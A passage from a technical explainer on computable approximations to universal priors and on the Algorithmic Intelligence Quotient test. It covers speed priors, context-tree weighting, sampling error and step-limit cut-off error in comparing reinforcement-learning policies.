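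An earlier method by Vladimir Vovk sets the limits on running time and program bits in advance. Vovk's predictor runs in polynomial time, but it only covers sources within those limits. The S_Kt predictor does not require setting these limits in advance.

Filan and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound for S_Fast only on deterministic sequences. Random sources are difficult because the programs have to contain the coin flips, and S_Fast counts each bit of a program twice. An environment that tosses m coins has 2^m possible sequences of flips, and S_Fast divides the weight of each by 2^(2m). The environment's total weight therefore falls by a factor of 2^m, while under S_Kt the flips cause no such loss. A policy's skill at handling noise will therefore count for less under S_Fast.

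None of these bounds guarantees that a speed prior ranks policies in the same order as the Solomonoff prior, because a discounted score depends mostly on the first few presses.

### Context-tree weighting

A second approach replaces the set of all programs with a smaller class that is easier to compute with. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) used this approach in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* to build MC-AIXI-CTW, which they presented as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. The agent plans by sampling possible futures. They tested it on small problems such as tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman.

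Its environments are *prediction suffix trees*. The most recent bits of the history, read one at a time, determine a path from the root of the tree to a leaf, which gives the probability that the next bit is 1. If the bits that followed earlier visits to that leaf were a zeros and b ones, this probability is (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1).

For the two-button agent, suppose a tree can look only at the last bit before the reward, which records the button just pressed. There are two possible trees. One has a single leaf and treats both buttons alike, while the other has a separate leaf for each button.

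A tree whose description is Γ bits long has weight 2^(−Γ). To describe a tree, we go through its nodes from the top and write 1 for each node that branches and 0 for each leaf. A leaf at the maximum depth needs no bit, because the tree can't branch there. At maximum depth 1 the two descriptions are 0 and 1, so each tree has weight 1/2. At maximum depth 2 there are five trees, with descriptions 0, 100, 101, 110 and 111. The first has weight 1/2 and the others 1/8 each. The weights always add up to 1, and every tree predicts a next bit, so no probability is missing.

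Suppose the agent presses A, B, A, B and receives 1, 0, 1, 0. The single-leaf tree gives these rewards a probability of 3/128. The branching tree gives them 9/64, six times as much, so its share of the weight rises from 1/2 to 6/7. If the agent presses A again, the branching tree gives a reward probability 5/6 and the single-leaf tree gives it 1/2. The weighted average is 11/14, or about 0.79.

We can now score policies exactly. If the agent lives for three presses, with the usual weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the depth-1 prior gives these scores:

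| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| "Always A" | 56/128 |
| "Always B" | 56/128 |
| "Stay or switch" | 59/128 |

With a finite lifetime, the calculation involves only finitely many fractions, so a program can even confirm the tie between the first two policies.

The number of trees grows extremely fast, from 5 at depth 2 to 677 at depth 4 and 458,330 at depth 5. *Context-tree weighting* (CTW) avoids going through them one by one. It stores one full tree and computes a probability at each node from the data that reached it:

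P(node) = ½ · (probability if the tree stops here) + ½ · P(left branch) · P(right branch).

At the maximum depth, only the first probability applies, without the factor ½. At the top, P is exactly the weighted average over all the trees. A new bit affects only the nodes along one path, so the work per bit is proportional to the depth.

### How a tree's length enters the bound

In the environment "switching pays", a press earns 1 if it differs from the previous press. To predict the reward, a tree has to branch on the current press, the previous reward and the previous press, so it needs depth 3. The full tree of depth 3 has 7 branchings and 8 leaves. If 3 is also the maximum depth, its description is 7 bits long and its weight is 1/128.

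Veness and colleagues prove that the mixture's estimates of a policy's value approach the true values if some tree in the class describes the environment. When the agent receives only one bit per press, as here, the expected squared errors over b presses add up to at most

2H³r² · [ Γ + ℓ · (½ log₂(b/ℓ) + 1) ].

Here H is the number of future presses the value covers, r is the largest possible reward, ℓ is the number of leaves, and b is at least ℓ. The bound holds for every policy.

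For "switching pays" over 8,192 presses, Γ is 7 and the term for the leaves is 8 · 6 = 48. If the value counts only the next reward, the bound is 2 · 55 = 110, or about 0.013 per press. If the maximum depth were 5, each of the 8 leaves would need a bit in the description, which would raise Γ to 15 and the bound to 126. Γ doesn't depend on b, but the term for learning the leaf probabilities grows with the logarithm of b.

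### When the true environment is not in the class

If no tree in the class describes the environment, a further term enters the bound. For any mixture of environments, Veness and colleagues show that the expected squared prediction errors add up to at most

min [ ln(1/w) + D(μ‖ρ) ], over all members ρ of the class,

where w is the weight of ρ, and D(μ‖ρ) measures how much worse ρ predicts the data than the true environment μ does. If this divergence keeps growing in proportion to the number of presses, the bound no longer guarantees that the predictions improve.

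This happens if we try to learn "switching pays" with trees of depth 1. Suppose the agent chooses its buttons by tossing a coin. Each button then earns a reward half the time, so the best prediction a depth-1 tree can make is 1/2. The true environment predicts every reward correctly, so D grows by one bit per press, however much experience the agent has.

Both depth-1 trees treat rewards of 0 and 1 symmetrically, so every policy that ignores its rewards has the same score. A policy that alternates between the buttons therefore scores no higher than the others that ignore their rewards, although under "switching pays" it would earn a reward on every press after the first.

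Deeper trees can represent this environment, but no fixed depth is enough for some others. Suppose pressing A gives a reward at step t if t has an odd number of ones in binary, and pressing B gives a reward otherwise. A short program can compute this rule, so the environment has substantial weight in the Solomonoff prior. If a fixed number of recent bits determined the next reward, an agent that always pressed A would eventually see the rewards settle into a repeating pattern. They never do, so no prediction suffix tree of finite depth describes this environment exactly.

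Veness and colleagues point out that the bound also implies that if the mixture keeps predicting badly, the class contains no good model of the environment. Such predictions can alert an agent to the problem while it is running, but they don't help someone who has to compare two policies before the first press.

### Kosoy's frugal universal prior

Speed priors cover a wide range of environments but take too long to compute, while tree priors are fast but leave out simple environments. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks for a prior, or a family of priors, that avoids both problems. Kosoy lists four requirements for this *frugal universal prior*:

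- It gives more probability to hypotheses that are simpler to describe.
- It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models of the real world.
- For each hypothesis, an algorithm can feasibly find an approximately optimal policy, for example in time polynomial in the lengths of the history and the hypothesis's description.
- If no mistake is irreversible, a feasible learning algorithm has a good bound on its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with the best policy.

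The last requirement needs care, because some environments are easy to describe but slow to learn. An environment that gives reward only after the agent enters the correct 20-bit password takes about 20 extra bits to describe. There are about a million possible passwords, so the agent needs about half a million attempts on average. Each extra bit doubles this number, so no regret bound can be polynomial in the description length for all such environments.

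Ordinary programs fail the third requirement because they can use any amount of computation or never respond. Kosoy thinks simply imposing resource limits doesn't work well either, perhaps because the limits have nothing to do with how a program's parts fit together. Environments with few states are feasible but not rich enough. A world of 20 objects with 10 possible states each has 10^20 states, so a practical algorithm can't treat them all separately.

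Kosoy therefore looks for a language for building large environments out of simple parts. One candidate combines parts that don't interact and processes that run on different timescales. An algorithm can find the optimal policy for such an environment in time polynomial in the length of its description, but regret bounds are listed as future work. Another candidate, *string machines*, builds automata from diagrams, and Ali Cataltepe later added a way to account for computing time. A third is a logic that combines logical and probabilistic reasoning, but its higher-order version is not yet fully defined. In a later review, Kosoy called the problem "still very much open" and reported some preliminary results.

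These requirements are stricter than necessary for comparing two policies. In a partially observable Markov decision process, for example, simulating the environment takes polynomial time, but finding an approximately optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Comparing two given policies only requires estimating how well each one does, so a prior that fails the third requirement could still be practical for ranking them.

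### Neural networks as computable substitutes

Kosoy finds it plausible that deep learning algorithms, such as the transformers behind today's language models, already learn according to a frugal universal prior. If so, a theory of deep learning could help identify that prior. Sterkenburg reports that researchers regularly suggest that Solomonoff induction may help explain why deep learning works, and lists several papers from 2024 and 2025 that do so.

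*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) presents language models as computable counterparts of Solomonoff's ideal predictor. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) considers programs that draw a parameter at random and then generate data from a model with that parameter. This corresponds to Bayesian learning in a fixed, computable class of models. Context-tree weighting has the same structure, and its parameter consists of the tree and its leaf probabilities.

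A trained language model gives a probability to every possible next symbol, so it could serve as the prior in a comparison. It would generate the observations and rewards in response to each policy's actions, and a program could compute both policies' scores to any accuracy. But two models trained on different data could rank the same policies differently, as two reference machines can.

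## Estimating scores by sampling environments

The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, but it is easy to sample from. If we feed the reference machine random bits, it runs each program with probability equal to that program's weight. So instead of summing over all environments, we can run a policy in a few thousand random ones and average its rewards. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* implements this as a test, the *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient* (AIQ), which is the most direct attempt to compare policies under the prior.

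### Drawing and running the programs

The test's reference machine runs an extended version of BF, a tiny programming language by Urban Müller. A BF program works on a row of memory cells and has a pointer to one of them. Its eight instructions move the pointer left or right, raise or lower the number in the current cell, read, write, and start or end a loop. Legg and Veness added an instruction that puts a random number in the cell, so that environments can involve chance. In their main experiments the numbers run from 0 to 4 and wrap around. The test works as follows:

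1. Draw a program at random, continuing until the symbol that ends a program comes up. Delete pointless code, such as a step right followed by a step left. Discard the program if it has no instruction to read or none to write.
2. Use the program's first bit, which is also random, to decide whether to reverse the sign of every reward.
3. In each cycle, give the program the agent's past actions as input and run it. The first number it writes is the reward, scaled to lie between −100 and +100, and the next is the observation. If it tries to write more than that, end the cycle's computation.
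4. If the program needs more than 1,000 steps in any cycle, discard it.
5. After a fixed number of cycles, record the agent's average reward. Repeat for N programs and average the results.

The final average needs no weights, because sampling already picks short programs more often. The AIQ test also doesn't need to work out how complex each environment is. The C-test, an older test based on predicting sequences, required this, and for a 15-symbol program it meant running over 2 trillion other programs. The drawback is that the AIQ test gives the length of only one program for each environment, and that program may not be the shortest.

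Because of the random sign, every policy that ignores its rewards, including one that acts at random, scores zero apart from sampling error. If "always A" earns 40 in some environment, it earns −40 in the reversed version, which is equally likely. So "always A" and "always B" tie on this machine, and only a policy that responds to its rewards can score above zero.

The test also drops the discount, because discounting gives the least weight to late cycles, when the agent has learnt the most. Legg and Veness count all cycles equally, in runs of up to 100,000. This reverses some judgements about what makes a good policy. The policy with 22 advice bits comes within a millionth of AIXI's discounted score, but it plays well only for its first 21 presses, about 0.02% of a run of 100,000 cycles.

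### The agents and their order

Legg and Veness compared six agents in 2011 that are simple by later standards. *Random* acts at random. *Freq* ignores observations and usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far. Three agents use Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action after each observation. Q(0) is the basic version, Q(λ) also passes credit back to earlier steps, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. The sixth agent, MC-AIXI, plans with context trees.

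Each test used 10,000 programs, except those of MC-AIXI, which was too slow for that many. In runs of 100,000 cycles, the order from worst to best was Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ), and MC-AIXI, as Legg and Veness had expected. All the learning agents scored lower in shorter runs. Their order stayed the same, except that MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn.

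Legg and Veness got similar results when they changed the number of symbols to 2, 10 or 20, swapped the order of reward and observation, or raised the step limit. These are all small changes to one machine, so the results don't show how a quite different reference machine would rank the agents.

### How many environments a comparison needs

Suppose each policy's result in an environment lies between 0 and 1, and the true averages of two policies differ by 0.01. (On the AIQ scale, which is 200 points wide, this is a difference of 2 points.) If the results have standard deviation σ, the average of N of them has a standard error of σ/√N. The true average lies within 1.96 standard errors of the sample average about 95% of the time. For results between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2. If each policy runs on its own sample of N programs, the standard error of the difference is therefore at most

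√(1/(4N) + 1/(4N)) = 1/√(2N).

An interval of ±0.01 takes about 19,000 programs per policy, but this isn't enough. Half the time, the observed difference will be below 0.01, and the interval will include zero. With an interval of ±0.005, the comparison correctly finds the better policy about 97.5% of the time. This takes

N = ½ · (1.96/0.005)² ≈ 77,000 programs per policy.

We can usually do better by running both policies on the same programs and averaging the differences. A sample that happens to be easy then raises both averages. Legg and Veness call this the method of common random numbers and write its effect as

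Var(difference) = Var(π₁) + Var(π₂) − 2 Cov(π₁, π₂),

where the covariance is positive if the policies tend to do well in the same environments.

Suppose that in a typical sample of 600 programs, π₁ earns 0.3 more than π₂ in 25 of them, 0.3 less in 5, and the same in the other 570. The average difference is 0.3 · 20/600 = 0.01, as before. But the variance of the difference is only 0.0044 per program, so about 680 programs are enough.

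| How the policies run | Variance per program | Programs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 0.5 | 77,000 for each policy |
| Same programs, correlation 0.9 | 0.05 | 7,700 |
| Same programs, equal results in 570 of 600 | 0.0044 | 680 |
| Same programs, exactly opposite results | 1 | 154,000 |

The last row shows that separate samples are better than paired ones when one policy does well where the other does badly. Legg and Veness assume that the two policies' scores are positively correlated, which is reasonable when one policy is a slightly improved version of the other.

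The test also used *stratified sampling*, which divides the programs into groups by length and by the symbol patterns they contain. It runs more programs from the groups where results vary most, then weights each group by its known probability. This made the test about four times as efficient. It also shifted runs away from the shortest programs. When the agent was HLQ, programs of up to 10 symbols made up almost 40% of the environments but only 20% of the runs. Running each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, usually improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5.

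Halving the gap between two policies' scores still quadruples the number of programs we need to sample, so a gap of a millionth would take about 8 trillion programs per policy with separate samples. We can compute this number in advance.

### Repeating the experiment

Ondřej Vadinský, a researcher in Prague, repeated the experiments with newly drawn programs. Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, gives the change in each agent's best score relative to the original, with confidence intervals:

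| Agent | 1,000 cycles | 10,000 cycles | 100,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The order of the agents' highest scores stayed the same. In the longest runs, the first four agents all lost about one point. A slightly harder sample of programs would lower their scores this way while leaving the differences between the agents almost unchanged, which is why pairing works.

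MC-AIXI's scores changed more, but Vadinský didn't know which settings Legg and Veness had used. He tried 840 combinations of settings, which averaged 47.5 in runs of 100,000 cycles. The 192 combinations that planned at least two steps ahead, explored less over time and used trees of depth 8 averaged 51.9. The 16 that planned only one step ahead, explored at a constant rate and used deeper trees averaged 26.8. Each combination is a different policy, so "MC-AIXI beats Q-learning" is a claim about the best settings anyone has found for each.

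In one result that contradicted the original, the order of the agents changed when Vadinský varied the number of symbols, and with it the number of available actions. Every agent except Freq scored lower as the number of actions grew, and MC-AIXI's score fell the most. He suggests that the agents' settings may have been too finely tuned to the five-symbol machine. If so, the original ranking partly measured how well each agent had been tuned.

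Vadinský also found that in some sampled programs the reward depends only on chance, and in others a random number overwrites the agent's action before it can have any effect. Such environments give all policies the same expected reward, so they add noise to a comparison but can't favour either policy. A second paper by Vadinský, from 2018, analyses what the programs do (semantic analysis) to improve the test's environments.

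*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018), the full account of the reproduction, concludes that the test seems reliable but is sensitive to its settings, and that its environments may not yet be complex enough to reveal large differences between agents. *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) still considers it the most suitable candidate for a practical test.

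Later work has applied the test to newer learning methods. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) compared Q-learning with two deep reinforcement learning methods, Vanilla Policy Gradient and Proximal Policy Optimisation. With enough training, all three reached similar maximum scores, but in short runs their scores differed greatly, and both deep learning methods started lower than Q-learning. Two Czech theses supervised by Vadinský tested other agents. *Vyhodnocení agentů hlubokého Q-učení pomocí testu algoritmického IQ* (Dvořák, 2024) tested deep Q-learning, and *Vyhodnocení agenta SARSA v testu algoritmického IQ* (Kurek, 2024) tested SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning.

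Pereyda (2025) uses the abbreviation AIQ for a different framework, the "Artificial Intelligence Quotient", which measures how complex and how similar the tasks in a benchmark are. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, tests current AI models with problems based on algorithmic information theory, but it centres on compression and prediction and is not a version of the original AIQ test.

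### What the step limit leaves out

All the error bars so far describe *sampling error*, which comes from running only some of the programs. It shrinks as the sample grows, and we can state how large it probably is. *Cut-off error* comes from programs that exceed the step limit and so are missing from every sample, however large.

About 90% of the BF programs that Legg and Veness drew stayed within 1,000 steps per cycle. Sampling error is the only error in estimating the average over those programs. The average over all programs also depends on the other 10%, which may include some that respond after 1,001 steps, some that respond after a trillion, and some that never respond.

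Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 again, and suppose π₁ averages 0.620 and π₂ averages 0.600 over the programs that stay within the limit. The sample is so large that the interval for the difference is only ±0.001. Now suppose programs with a total weight of 0.03 respond after about a billion steps, and that π₁ averages 0.1 in them while π₂ averages 0.8. The rest of the discarded programs never respond and count as zero. The true scores are

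V(π₁) = 0.9 · 0.620 + 0.03 · 0.1 = 0.561,

V(π₂) = 0.9 · 0.600 + 0.03 · 0.8 = 0.564.

So π₂ is the better policy. Someone who tests the ranking by raising the step limit sees this:

| Step limit | Programs kept | Average of π₁ | Average of π₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.620 | 0.600 |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 0.620 | 0.600 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 93% | 0.603 | 0.606 |

The ranking looks settled because a thousandfold increase in the step limit changes nothing. Legg and Veness also raised their limit and saw no measurable effect. This is some evidence that few programs need slightly more than 1,000 steps to respond, but little evidence about programs that need far more.

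We can still compute a crude bound on the effect of the missing programs. If their total weight is 0.1, they can shift the difference between two policies' scores by at most 0.1. The ranking is therefore certain only if the policies' average scores on the programs we kept differ by more than 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. On the AIQ scale this is about 22 points, almost as much as the 25 points between the worst and best groups of MC-AIXI settings. As with dovetailing, programs that compute forever without responding always count toward this bound, and no computable rule gives a limit high enough for a given accuracy.

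Discarding stalled programs is also a choice about how to interpret stopping. It removes them from the average instead of counting them as zero reward or as death. This resembles renormalisation, which favoured the policy that took more risks in the perilous environment.

Long programs that never come up in the sample are a smaller problem. Each is drawn with probability equal to its weight, and rewards are bounded, so an interval based on the largest possible variance already allows for them. However, an interval based on the variance observed in the sample may be too narrow. Suppose two policies earn the same reward in each of 10,000 sampled programs. The observed variance of the difference is then zero, so the interval is 0 ± 0. But if the policies differed in programs with a total weight of 0.0003, a sample of this size would miss all of them about 5% of the time. We can therefore conclude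 only that the gap is probably below 0.0003.

### The anytime test

Another way to deal with slow programs is to exclude them from the definition of the score, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe did in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), a year before the AIQ test. They wanted a test that could measure people, animals and machines at any level of ability and any speed. They also wanted an *anytime* test, which the examiner can stop at any moment to get a provisional score that tends to become more accurate with more time. Human IQ tests were not a suitable model because, as *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) recounts, Sanghi and Dowe had written simple programs in 2003 that scored about as well on them as a person would.

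Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require the environments to respond immediately, to be balanced in expected score, and to discriminate, meaning that better behaviour must earn more reward. They also replace K with a computable measure of complexity and give complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter's score does. Their proposal includes four versions of the test, which differ in whether they adjust the environments' difficulty to the examinee's level and whether they take the examinee's speed into account.

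*The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) describes a project to build such a test. An early prototype used small worlds of 3, 6 or 9 states, with rewards that followed a fixed random path through them, and estimated a world's complexity by compressing its description with gzip. People did no better in it than basic Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect this was because the worlds contained only simple random patterns, which suit algorithms. They also object that such worlds are far from the set of all programs, so a score in them is no longer an estimate of universal intelligence.

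Adaptive tests have another drawback for comparing two policies. If π₁ does well early on, it moves to harder environments while π₂ stays with easier ones. Because the policies no longer run in the same environments, the comparison loses much of the benefit of pairing and depends on the test's complexity measure to put the two results on one scale.
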